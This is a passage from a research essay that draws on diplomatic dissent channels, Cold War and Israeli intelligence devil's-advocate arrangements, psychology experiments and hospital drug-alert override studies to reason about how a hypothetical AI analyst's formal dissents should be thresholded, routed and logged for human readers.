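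The counts also omit dissents that people were afraid to send. The Foreign Service Journal counts 75 messages in President Carter's four years, or about 19 a year, and 84 in the twelve years of Reagan and the first Bush, or seven a year. Bird's figures fall from 28 in 1977 to five in 1983. Purcell's dozen messages do not explain the drop, since 1977 would still have had at least 16 without them.

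Officials disagreed about why formal dissents had declined. John Reinertson, who had just finished a term as chair of the Open Forum, told Bird that fear was "fairly pervasive". Alfred Atherton, the director general of the Foreign Service, thought the decline might mean the system was working, because people were getting their views across in other ways. POGO heard similar explanations in 2020. A record of disagreements raised through ordinary routes would help decide between them. If those disagreements had risen while formal dissents fell, Atherton would probably be right. If both had fallen, Reinertson's explanation would look stronger. Without such a record, fear is the better-supported explanation, because investigators confirmed several cases of retaliation, but it is impossible to say how much of the decline it explains.

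Heavy use of the channel does not prove that dissent is safe. Purcell received the worst performance rating of his career in the channel's busiest year, and the grievance board concluded that his superiors had penalised him for using it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, every dissenter who answered a 2016 survey reported some negative consequence. The group was small and was reporting its own perceptions, but colleagues who hear such accounts may well keep quiet.

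The clearest recent use of the channel came in March 2025, when more than 700 people signed a message to Secretary of State Marco Rubio opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling* (2025) relied on an anonymous official and a copy of the message seen by Reuters. The administration had by then decided to end nearly 5,800 of the 6,200 multi-year aid awards it had reviewed.

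No message from 2026 seems to have become public. A section of the State Department (2025) manual dated that November still says staff may use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". The diplomats' professional association estimates that roughly 2,000 Foreign Service officers left in 2025, KEYT reports. The number of messages could therefore fall even if those who stayed were just as willing to dissent, and they may be less willing. A December note from The Steady State (2026), a group of former officials, quotes former ambassador Bob Cekuta as saying that diplomats are now afraid to tell Washington the truth, though it gives no figures.

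### Rules a machine could inherit

The requirement to try other routes first would also suit an AI analyst. The analyst could send each objection to the drafters with its evidence and a probability, set a deadline for their reply, and dissent formally only if their answer did not resolve the objection. Suppose the lenient system raised its 135 objections this way, 40 of them correct. If the drafters fixed 20 of the errors and persuaded the system to withdraw 80 of its 95 false objections, 35 formal dissents would remain, and 20 of them would be right. Precision would rise from 30% to 57%, and the system would still have caught all 40 errors.

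Those numbers are invented, and the drafters might do worse. They would have to answer 135 objections, and could easily neglect the task. They are also most likely to reject an objection that challenges an assumption they all share, so a system that gives way too readily would withdraw the dissents readers most need. The agency should keep withdrawn objections in the log and check later how many were correct. It also needs an exception for urgent cases, which Holzer says the department allows.

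Working through the other routes takes effort for a diplomat, so it shows some commitment, but in software it shows only persistence. The department's requirement that messages be "well-grounded and well-argued" would also screen out few of an AI's dissents, since a language model can write a fluent case for almost anything.

An agency could copy the State Department's rule that supervisors may not block a dissent message. An ambassador must transmit a dissent promptly, and doing so does not imply agreement. The Policy Planning Staff can reject a message only if it fails the channel's criteria. An AI analyst would need a similar gatekeeper, preferably someone who had no part in the disputed judgment, and a record of every rejection.

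The duty to reply is also worth keeping, provided that a person writes the reply. An agency could have a second AI system draft the replies, which would make dissents much easier to handle. But if officials merely approved those drafts, nobody with authority would have considered the objection.

Holzer suggests that colleagues ask whether the benefit of speaking out outweighs the harm of saying nothing, and whether they care more about the issue than about their own psychological welfare. A diplomat who answers yes and signs the message gives readers some evidence of conviction. Signing takes no personal courage for an AI analyst and so gives no such evidence, which means its dissents would have to rest on the threshold of stakes and confidence instead.

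## The 1974 proposal for a standing devil's advocate in US intelligence

An agency can also make disagreement somebody's job. In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing an official, soon nicknamed the devil's advocate, to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Like an AI analyst, a devil's advocate risks little by objecting. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the head of US intelligence wanted a similar role for challenging agreed judgments. The plan was never carried out, but the officials who argued over it worked out when a routine challenge might be worth making.

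### The October 1973 failure

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two days earlier, the US agencies had jointly judged that major hostilities remained unlikely. On the morning of the attack, analysts wrote in the intelligence bulletin that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria.

According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern at the National Security Agency decided in September that war was imminent, and others there gradually agreed. But the NSA was not allowed to produce finished intelligence, so it could not publish her view, and when she briefed the CIA on 4 October she met scepticism. In Israel, five of the six senior military intelligence analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought a day before the attack that war was certain or highly likely, but the officials who read their directorate's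 estimates did not know this. A devil's advocate was an indirect remedy, because both services already had sincere dissenters and only needed to show readers their views.

William Colby had been Director of Central Intelligence for about a month when the war began. Henry Kissinger told him that the failure came more from misinterpretation than from missing facts. Colby agreed, and wrote that the analytical process needed an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. The person who forwarded his staff's first recommendations predicted that everyone would want a challenge mechanism and then disagree about the details.

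### The options

General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community, first tested the idea in January 1974, when one of his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham then suggested that the officer responsible for an estimate could appoint someone to look for loopholes in earlier papers on the subject. Where agencies already disagreed, the dissenting agency could do this. For estimates that had passed unanimously year after year, he proposed an "artificial" dissent, printed in an annex and labelled as such.

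Unanimity is a weak sign that a judgment needs challenging, though. Agencies may agree for years because the answer is obvious, or because they have stopped checking. They may also share a source, as in 1973, when American estimates relied heavily on Israel's. An advocate who had to challenge every unanimous judgment would spend most of his time on easy ones that were right.

The full study, *A Proposal for a "Challenge Mechanism" for the Intelligence Community*, was not finished until November 1974. Its staff interviewed current and former managers about whether the idea would work. The options ranged from an occasional consultant to a panel of three or four eminent people to a new office as large as the one that ran the estimates. The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect. An agency trying out an AI analyst should expect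 the same. If the drafting analysts all like the system, it may only be because its objections are easy to ignore.

### What officials had against it

Some interviewees thought that role-playing pushes an advocate towards increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is acting. Instructing an AI system to object to everything would have a similar result, even though the system has no audience to play up to, because it would have to oppose sound judgments with whatever weak arguments it could find.

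Others said that many papers are unsuited to a devil's advocate, either because of their subject or because the White House needs them quickly. An AI analyst could write a dissent before those deadlines, but its readers would have no more time to consider it.

The objection that seems most damaging to me came from a national intelligence officer, who asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, after an advocate had argued the other side. The analysts would have no grounds to concede that the advocate was right. George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, expected the result to confuse policymakers.

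Readers can infer from a sincere dissent that a competent person saw the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. An assigned dissent shows only that someone could write a contrary argument, which is nearly always true. Carver made a related point in his memo "Devilish Advocacy", where he wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

Richard Shryock, who ran the division that produced the study, wanted the challenge to go to analysts and not to their customers. He thought analysts had preconceptions that their colleagues reinforced, and that they focused too much on the daily reporting. His ideal challenger would have different preconceptions and would not read all the new intelligence. Under his plan, routine objections would be logged as disagreements. An AI system could do this work for every draft, and an agency could deliberately withhold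 the daily reporting from it, but the drafters would still have to read what it produced.

### A test based on stakes

Even the sceptics made an exception for high-stakes judgments. A former head of CIA analysis said the idea had merit, if any, where the outcome the minority feared "would have very serious consequences for the U.S." A former estimates officer wanted the main judgment to be as firm as the evidence allowed, accompanied by a worst-case analysis when the alternative outcome would be very serious. Carver himself agreed that papers needed special care when an error could be disastrous.

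In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, turned this into a rule. Normally, a paper would get a devil's advocate only if it met at least one of these conditions:

- it was unusually significant for US interests and policies
- its judgments were clearly controversial
- its estimates, if wrong, would probably have very important and adverse effects on US policy

The advocate would be a senior officer who stayed with the paper throughout and sought out other people's dissents. When a mistake could do very serious damage, the advocate and the officer in charge would report in writing to Colby or the agency heads.

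Wilson's last condition is an early version of a stakes threshold. It would have applied to the October 1973 judgment, because wrongly calling war unlikely has very serious consequences. The condition about controversy might not have applied, because the agencies had little open disagreement. The first condition is so broad that most National Intelligence Estimates might meet it.

The rule doesn't account for how likely a judgment is to be wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 judgments in the earlier example meet Wilson's test, and 5% of them are wrong, the same as for the rest. The advocate challenges all 50 and is right about two or three. Readers get 95% fewer dissents than if he had challenged all 1,000 judgments, but precision is still 5%. Such low precision can be tolerable when the stakes are high, but readers still don't know which of the 50 to worry about. To help them, the advocate needs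 his own estimate of how likely each judgment is to be wrong.

One staff chief wanted to reserve challenges for important papers with very uncertain evidence. In a 1977 CIA study of estimates, several people who found devil's advocacy useful advised confining it to important questions with substantial uncertainty and debate. But a rule that depends on the drafters' uncertainty could miss the most dangerous judgments, which may be the ones they feel sure about.

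There is no known record of Colby acting on Wilson's memo. Most senior officials thought the existing estimates system could handle challenges, and Wilson had his own doubts about a separate institution. The idea came back in other forms. In 1976, in an exercise with separate political origins, outside teams competed with government analysts in assessing Soviet forces. Two of the three contests caused little controversy, but the third outside team, on Soviet objectives, wrote a polemic that promptly leaked. Two days after the September 11 attacks, the CIA's director ordered a "Red Cell" to write unconventional memos. These were meant to provoke thought and were not presented as authoritative, so readers did not have to choose between them and the agreed judgment.

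### The Israeli mobilisation of spring 1973

Israel had already acted on one warning that year, when reports in the spring indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, prepared the army for war in a costly effort called Blue-White. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, doubted that war was coming, and none came. Many accounts treat this as a false alarm that weakened Israel's response in October, when Zeira again thought war unlikely.

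If that is right, the alarm not only made people tired of warnings but also made Zeira's judgment look trustworthy. A false dissent from an AI analyst could likewise raise readers' confidence in the analysts it challenged, even the next time, when those analysts might be wrong.

But historians dispute the story. According to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, the spring alert was a sensible response to new facts. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to hit Israel's interior, and in April Libyan Mirages and Iraqi Hunters arrived in Egypt. The resulting discussions ended with a government directive to prepare for war at the end of the summer, close to when the war began. On this account, the alert produced good advice that the army ignored.

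Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the war, puts most of the blame on Zeira. Aderet (2023), in *The Historian Who Says Israel Didn't Screw Up the Yom Kippur War*, quotes him as calling the intelligence failure individual rather than system-wide. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2014), his explanation is also that Dayan and the prime minister, Golda Meir, were relying on secret listening devices buried outside Cairo to alert them to any Arab move, and did not know that the devices were off.

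That explanation matters when a system rarely dissents, because readers may come to treat its silence as approval, even of judgments it never reviewed.

Elazar's actions also do not fit well with the idea of a numbed army. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, says he put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira rated the chance of war as extremely low. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* says Elazar did not recommend full mobilisation until five the next morning. It also records an exchange about calling up reserves, in which one speaker argued that a needless call-up would waste money and spoil people's holidays, while failing to call up the reserves could bring disaster.

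The spring alert may have slowed that call-up, but one case with so many other possible explanations can't show by how much. Experiments on false alarms are better evidence.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel did create a standing devil's advocate. Its military intelligence service set up a control department in 1974, on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the war. According to Al Majalla, the department's role is to check and contradict other branches' assessments, and its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite turned out to be true."

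By October 2023 the unit had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that its commander's rank had fallen and that it had lost its relevance. The decline is consistent with readers tiring of compulsory objections, but the wider slide back towards consensus that Bar describes would have weakened the unit anyway.

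The unit's head nonetheless disagreed with the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report on a letter he wrote that December. He recalled arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He said he made this case in notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and at two intelligence meetings on 26 and 27 September.

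He was right that the agreed judgment was wrong. But a "confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, and the reported warnings gave no date more exact than "soon". *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard*, a peer-reviewed analysis, concludes that Israel had no concrete warning of the attack. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military's own investigations found that the main failure was overlooking the possibility that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. An official the unit had persuaded might still have left the border thinly defended.

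The warnings are also hard to evaluate. The officer himself gave the account after the attack, and The Times of Israel does not report how many other assessments his unit had contradicted or how often it had been right. If the unit contradicted nearly every assessment, it would be unremarkable that it was right about Hamas.

People with no duty to object were no better at getting their warnings accepted. Lawfare describes a young noncommissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids. A paper from IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes an email from an intelligence sergeant known as "V", who may be the same person. V warned that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered such warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

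The devil's advocate label therefore can't be the whole explanation. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that political leaders' worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. If so, a better threshold for formal disagreement would help an AI analyst only with readers willing to doubt the agreed judgment.

### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

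Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, has tested whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, and everyone began below $150,000. The messages they received were programmed in advance. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed, argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion, or made the same argument after the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate.

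Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers reported the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant suggested as many solutions as possible. One version had a sincere dissenter. The other three had a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, contradicted the assigned position, or matched it. All four versions used the same script.

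Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly. Even an advocate known to believe the position did not produce the same benefit when the experimenter had asked them to argue it. The magazine account gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how large that benefit was.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested genuine disagreement differently, with 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or genuinely disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured. This is useful support for Nemeth because these people held the opinions they argued for, while her "sincere" dissenters followed a script.

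Nemeth's "sincere" dissenters followed a script, so they were no more sincere than her devil's advocates. People's thinking was changed by their beliefs about why someone was objecting. The effect of an AI analyst's dissents would therefore depend on what readers believed about the system, regardless of what was going on inside it.

Nemeth also found that dissent can improve people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. A mistaken dissent may therefore have some value that precision does not measure. The benefit would mostly go to drafters who still had time to look for alternatives, and less to an official reading the finished estimate.

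### Whether readers would take a machine's objections as sincere

Readers would probably treat a machine's routine objections like those of a devil's advocate. If the machine is instructed to challenge every judgment, readers can't tell from an objection whether it estimates the chances differently, and Nemeth's results suggest that they may defend what they already think. Stating that the system "believes" its objection might not help, given what happened to the advocate who was known to be arguing her own view.

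An instruction to dissent only when the system's own estimate differs substantially from the agreed judgment might work better. It tells the system when to speak up without telling it what to conclude. Readers could check that the system usually agreed with the analysts, see its probability whenever it disagreed, and argue with it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't argue with someone who is only pretending. An AI analyst that revised its estimate when drafters produced new evidence, but not when they merely repeated themselves, would seem less like it was pretending.

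None of these experiments tested that arrangement. Participants thought they were dealing with people and met one dissenter in one session, so the results can't show how people would treat a dissenter's fiftieth objection. Trials of language models as devil's advocates provide more direct evidence about machine dissenters.

An agency that wants both kinds of challenge should keep them separate. The system could write a counterargument to every draft, label it as an exercise, and send it only to the drafters. It would send its formal dissents to readers under a different name. If both arrived in the same format, readers could reasonably mistake a real warning for another exercise.

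## Drug alerts in hospitals: what happens when most warnings are overridden

Doctors and nurses who prescribe by computer can receive thousands of automated warnings a year, so they are a better guide than Nemeth's participants to how readers would treat an AI analyst that kept objecting. They dismiss most of these warnings, often rightly.

### From order to override

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software compares the order with the patient's record and raises an alert if it finds a problem. The patient may be allergic to the drug, take another drug that interacts with it, already have a prescription for it, or have kidneys too weak for the dose. Many hospitals license their list of interactions from a commercial supplier, which also grades each interaction by severity.

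*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the drug alerts at Johns Hopkins Bayview, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. Alerts appeared when prescribers tried to sign an order, and prescribers had to respond before they could continue. They could click "Erase Order" to accept the alert and cancel the drug, or "Override" to dismiss the alert and place the order. A single order could set off 18 alerts, and the window showed allergies, interactions and duplicates in the same font and colour. The software also raised duplicate alerts for drugs that staff routinely reorder several times a day.

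### How often prescribers are right to override

In a study of about 2 million outpatient drug orders, the software raised 157,483 alerts and prescribers overrode 53% of them. The researchers checked 600 of the overrides against patients' charts and judged 53% appropriate, meaning the prescriber had good reason to go ahead. In a three-year study of a 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate.

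Multiplying these figures suggests that prescribers wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the outpatient alerts and nearly three in ten of the inpatient ones. These are rough estimates, partly because the outpatient reviewers checked so few cases. But they show that prescribers sensibly ignored a lot of useless alerts and also missed many useful ones.

The averages also hide large differences between types of alert:

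| | Allergy alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient alerts that prescribers overrode | 77% | 78% |
| Outpatient overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | 92% | 12% |
| Inpatient overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | 96.5% | 2.2% |

Outpatient prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney ones. Someone who saw only the override rates would have thought the two types of alert were equally useful.

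Allergy alerts are often wrong because they rely on incorrect records. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a study of intensive care units, describes a patient whose seafood allergy was recorded as an iodine allergy, which set off an alert about a heart drug. Many other patients had already taken the drug safely.

Appropriateness also depends on who judges it. In the same study, two reviewers read each chart and counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the patient was at risk from the interaction, however rare the harm. By that standard, all 15 interaction overrides were inappropriate, though a doctor might reasonably accept the risk of a rare harm to give a patient a needed drug. Alerts also vary in quality. At another hospital, prescribers overrode every one of about 42,000 kidney alerts in a year, and reviewers judged 77%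 to 90% of the sampled overrides appropriate because most of the alerts should never have appeared.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that physicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. An agency that scored an AI analyst's dissents could get similarly varied results unless it decided beforehand how large an error counts as material.

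### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Readers who could perfectly tell good warnings from bad ones would override only the bad ones. The lenient AI system in the earlier example had a precision of 30%, so ideal readers would override 70% of its dissents. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit. A doctor who overrode ten of every eleven alerts might therefore have made no mistakes.

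Some experts have suggested that clinicians should accept at least 60% of alerts, but this figure is based on opinion, according to the intensive care study. The target would make sense only if at least 60% of alerts deserved to be accepted. Otherwise, the easiest way to meet it would be to accept bad warnings.

In the study of older patients, many of the alerts that needed no action concerned real risks that doctors were already managing. An AI analyst could make the same kind of mistake by dissenting over a source's poor record when the drafters have already discounted that source. If the judgment turned out to be wrong because of that source, the dissent would count as a success when precision is measured, but the reader would have learned nothing new. The system therefore needs to see the drafters' reasoning, as well as their conclusion, before it dissents.

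A prescriber who overrides an alert may still act on its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. If they did so, most of the overridden alerts had some effect. But doctors may pick whichever reason closes the alert fastest, so these figures probably overstate how often they followed the advice.

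Acceptances are no more reliable than overrides as a measure of whether an alert changed what a doctor did. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that when doctors accepted a blood pressure alert's suggested prescription, they signed the order only about a third of the time. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many physicians accepted an alert and then prescribed the same drug again, so the researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. Similarly, an agency should not rely on whether officials click "agree" or "dismiss" on an AI analyst's dissents. It would learn more by checking whether anyone changed the judgment, asked for more evidence or put off a decision that depended on it.

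### Defining alarm fatigue

Clinicians usually call alarm fatigue "alert fatigue", and researchers have often blamed it for high override rates without saying how to recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a working definition in only one. That review used the number of alerts to measure fatigue, but the number of alerts can't show whether anyone had stopped paying attention. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

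Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. By this definition, doctors who have rightly ignored 90% of a system's alerts since it was introduced are not fatigued. Doctors probably are fatigued if the share of serious alerts they act on falls from 80% in January to 50% by December while their workload and the quality of the alerts stay the same.

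This is a much better definition than a high override rate, though Ray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it. It can also miss doctors who already distrust alerts because of the software at their last hospital, since they may respond badly from the start and show no decline. An agency that introduced an AI analyst after years of poor automated warnings could have the same problem, so it should look at the initial level of response as well as any later decline.

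Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Worn-out readers would dismiss every type at similar rates, but readers still using judgment would not. By this test, the outpatient figures are mixed. Prescribers dismissed good alerts about kidneys as readily as bad alerts about allergies, which looks like fatigue. But the average override rate was only 53%, so they must have overridden some other types much less often. They may instead have dismissed the kidney alerts because they underestimated the danger to patients with weak kidneys. If so, explaining that danger better would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

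### Overload and desensitisation

Warnings could lose their effect in two ways. One is overload, where readers get so many uninformative warnings that they lack the time or attention to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less and less to a warning they see often. The remedy for overload is to send fewer useless warnings. Desensitisation might call for retiring old warnings or changing how they look.

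Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered about 326,000 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year.

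To study overload, the researchers compared each clinician's acceptance rate with how many patients the clinician saw, how ill those patients were, how many alerts arrived per visit and how many were repeats. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient within a year. With more than a million alerts, the researchers couldn't check which were informative, so they used repeats as a rough measure of uninformative ones. Repeats made up about 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts.

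The number of patients and visits made no clear difference to acceptance. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any given reminder, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% drop. The results for drug alerts were weaker, mainly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left hardly any room for a further drop.

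The 30% drop is large enough that more reminders could mean fewer acceptances in total. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder cuts the rate to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit. A fifth cuts it to about 10%, or 0.49 per visit. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2, so for many of them another reminder may not have helped.

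That calculation assumes the extra reminders caused the drop, which the study can't establish because it compared different clinicians and didn't change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who get more reminders also tend to have sicker patients and more to discuss at each visit, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by checking whether acceptance of new reminders started high and then fell. This happened with only one of six reminders, the one for flu vaccinations, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of desensitisation.

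Six reminders are not many, though, and these clinicians were already getting thousands a year, so they may have been numb to new reminders before the first one appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study therefore gives more support to overload from uninformative alerts than to desensitisation, but desensitisation is still possible, especially when a message rarely changes.

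Repeating a rejected warning was almost useless under either explanation. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time, and for reminders the figure was 88%. Some of those clinicians were surely right the first time, and nothing had changed since. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests letting prescribers "snooze" such an alert for a year.

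Intelligence agencies often return to the same subject year after year, so an AI analyst could easily repeat itself. Once readers have rejected a dissent, the analyst should log it and raise it again only when there is new evidence or the stakes have risen. But officials change jobs, and a new one may never have seen the original dissent. The analyst could include a one-line reference to it, so that newcomers learn about it and other readers don't have to reread it.

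### Removing the less serious alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept severe ones. Researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Of the orders that set off alerts, prescribers cancelled 5.3% before the change and 7.4% after it, a relative rise of about 40% but only 2.1 percentage points. Prescribers still overrode the alerts on more than nine in ten of these orders.

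These percentages imply that prescribers cancelled about 3,300 orders before the change and 2,900 after it. The hospital spared them more than 20,000 interruptions, and they cancelled a few hundred fewer orders. The change was probably worthwhile, since intermediate interactions are often manageable, but nobody checked whether the lost cancellations would have protected patients.

The higher acceptance rate may not mean that prescribers paid more attention. Among orders with only one alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the earlier figure covered both intermediate and severe alerts, while the later one covered only severe alerts. If prescribers had always accepted about 1.5% of intermediate alerts and 3.9% of severe ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the whole rise without changing anyone's behaviour. The researchers say they might have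 found no difference if they could have compared only severe alerts in both periods.

They had also hoped that prescribers would pay more attention to the remaining types of alert. But acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. If fatigue had been the main problem, removing so many alerts should have helped at least a little. One likely reason it didn't is that most of the remaining alerts were still unhelpful. Duplicate alerts, including those for routine reorders, made up 77% of the remaining single alerts.

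### Grading alerts by severity

A hospital can make serious alerts harder to ignore instead of removing the less serious ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals in 2004 and 2005 that took their alerts from the same interaction-checking service. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Prescribers there complied with 29% of all alerts and 100% of the most severe ones, compared with 10% and 34% at the other hospital.

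Prescribers at the first hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts because a "hard stop" prevented them from going ahead with the order. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009) adds that these alerts made up only 0.2% of that hospital's total, or about 64 in a year, and that alerts at the next level down required some action at the first hospital but didn't interrupt prescribers at the second. Because the hospitals differed in both severity labels and interruptions, the comparison can't show how much difference the labels made. Even without the labels, prescribers at the second hospital accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones.

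Other evidence suggests that severity labels alone have little effect. Patient Safety Solutions describes an outpatient study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than less severe ones. It contrasts this with another system that interrupted prescribers only for the top two severity levels and probably had a more clinically focused list of drug interactions. Prescribers using that system accepted 67% of the interrupting alerts.

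An agency could give an AI analyst a hard stop by holding an estimate until a senior official answered the system's dissent. This would guarantee a response, but it would also let software delay an urgent warning, and a forced response wouldn't show that the dissent was sound. If an agency used hard stops at all, they should be about as rare as they were at Paterno's hospital.

Severity is also hard to define. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. Database suppliers grade interactions for a generic patient, so a grade may not fit the patient a doctor is treating. One expert argued that an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative drug exists, since there is less reason to accept the risk. Similarly, a dissent is easier to justify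 when the reader has a simple way to hedge against the judgment being wrong.

### Alerts chosen for intensive care

The best recent evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024), Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested alerts limited to drug combinations that posed a high risk to intensive care patients. The units adopted these alerts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with units that had not.

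Patients in units with the tailored alerts received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, according to *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations*. A German-language review, *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, says that the trial included 9,887 patients and that staff also monitored the remaining high-risk combinations better. The trial is stronger evidence than the Johns Hopkins result because it was randomised and measured what patients received. Still, most of the high-risk combinations remained, though some were presumably justified.

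The Dutch researchers chose alerts to suit the patients the doctors were treating, while Johns Hopkins dropped a category from a supplier's list. That may explain some of the difference in results, although the two studies measured different things and no trial has compared the two approaches. Clinicians override many alerts even when the list has been carefully screened. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care practices had screened their interaction alerts to limit unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts, a far higher share than at Johns Hopkins, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. The sample came from the clinicians who overrode the most, so it may not represent overrides by other clinicians.

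### Cutting dissents without making them better

General Wilson's 1975 rule for devil's advocates would have cut the number of challenges without making them more likely to be right. The same would happen if an agency allowed the lenient AI system to dissent only on the most important quarter of its 1,000 judgments. If those judgments were no more likely than others to be wrong, readers would get about 34 dissents, of which 10 would be right. The strict system sends 35 dissents, of which 25 are right.

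But all 10 of the lenient system's correct dissents would concern important judgments, compared with only about six of the strict system's. Cutting dissents by stakes alone could therefore still be the better choice if officials kept reading dissents that were wrong seven times out of ten, though the drug studies suggest that many would stop. A threshold that combined stakes and confidence could allow dissent on weaker evidence when a judgment is important and require stronger evidence for the rest.

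Raising the threshold also means missing more errors. The Johns Hopkins paper cites a study of drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Limiting alerts to the drugs most clearly linked to it would have missed more than half of the patients at risk without making the remaining alerts more precise. Such missed cases are another reason to log the disagreements the system no longer sends.

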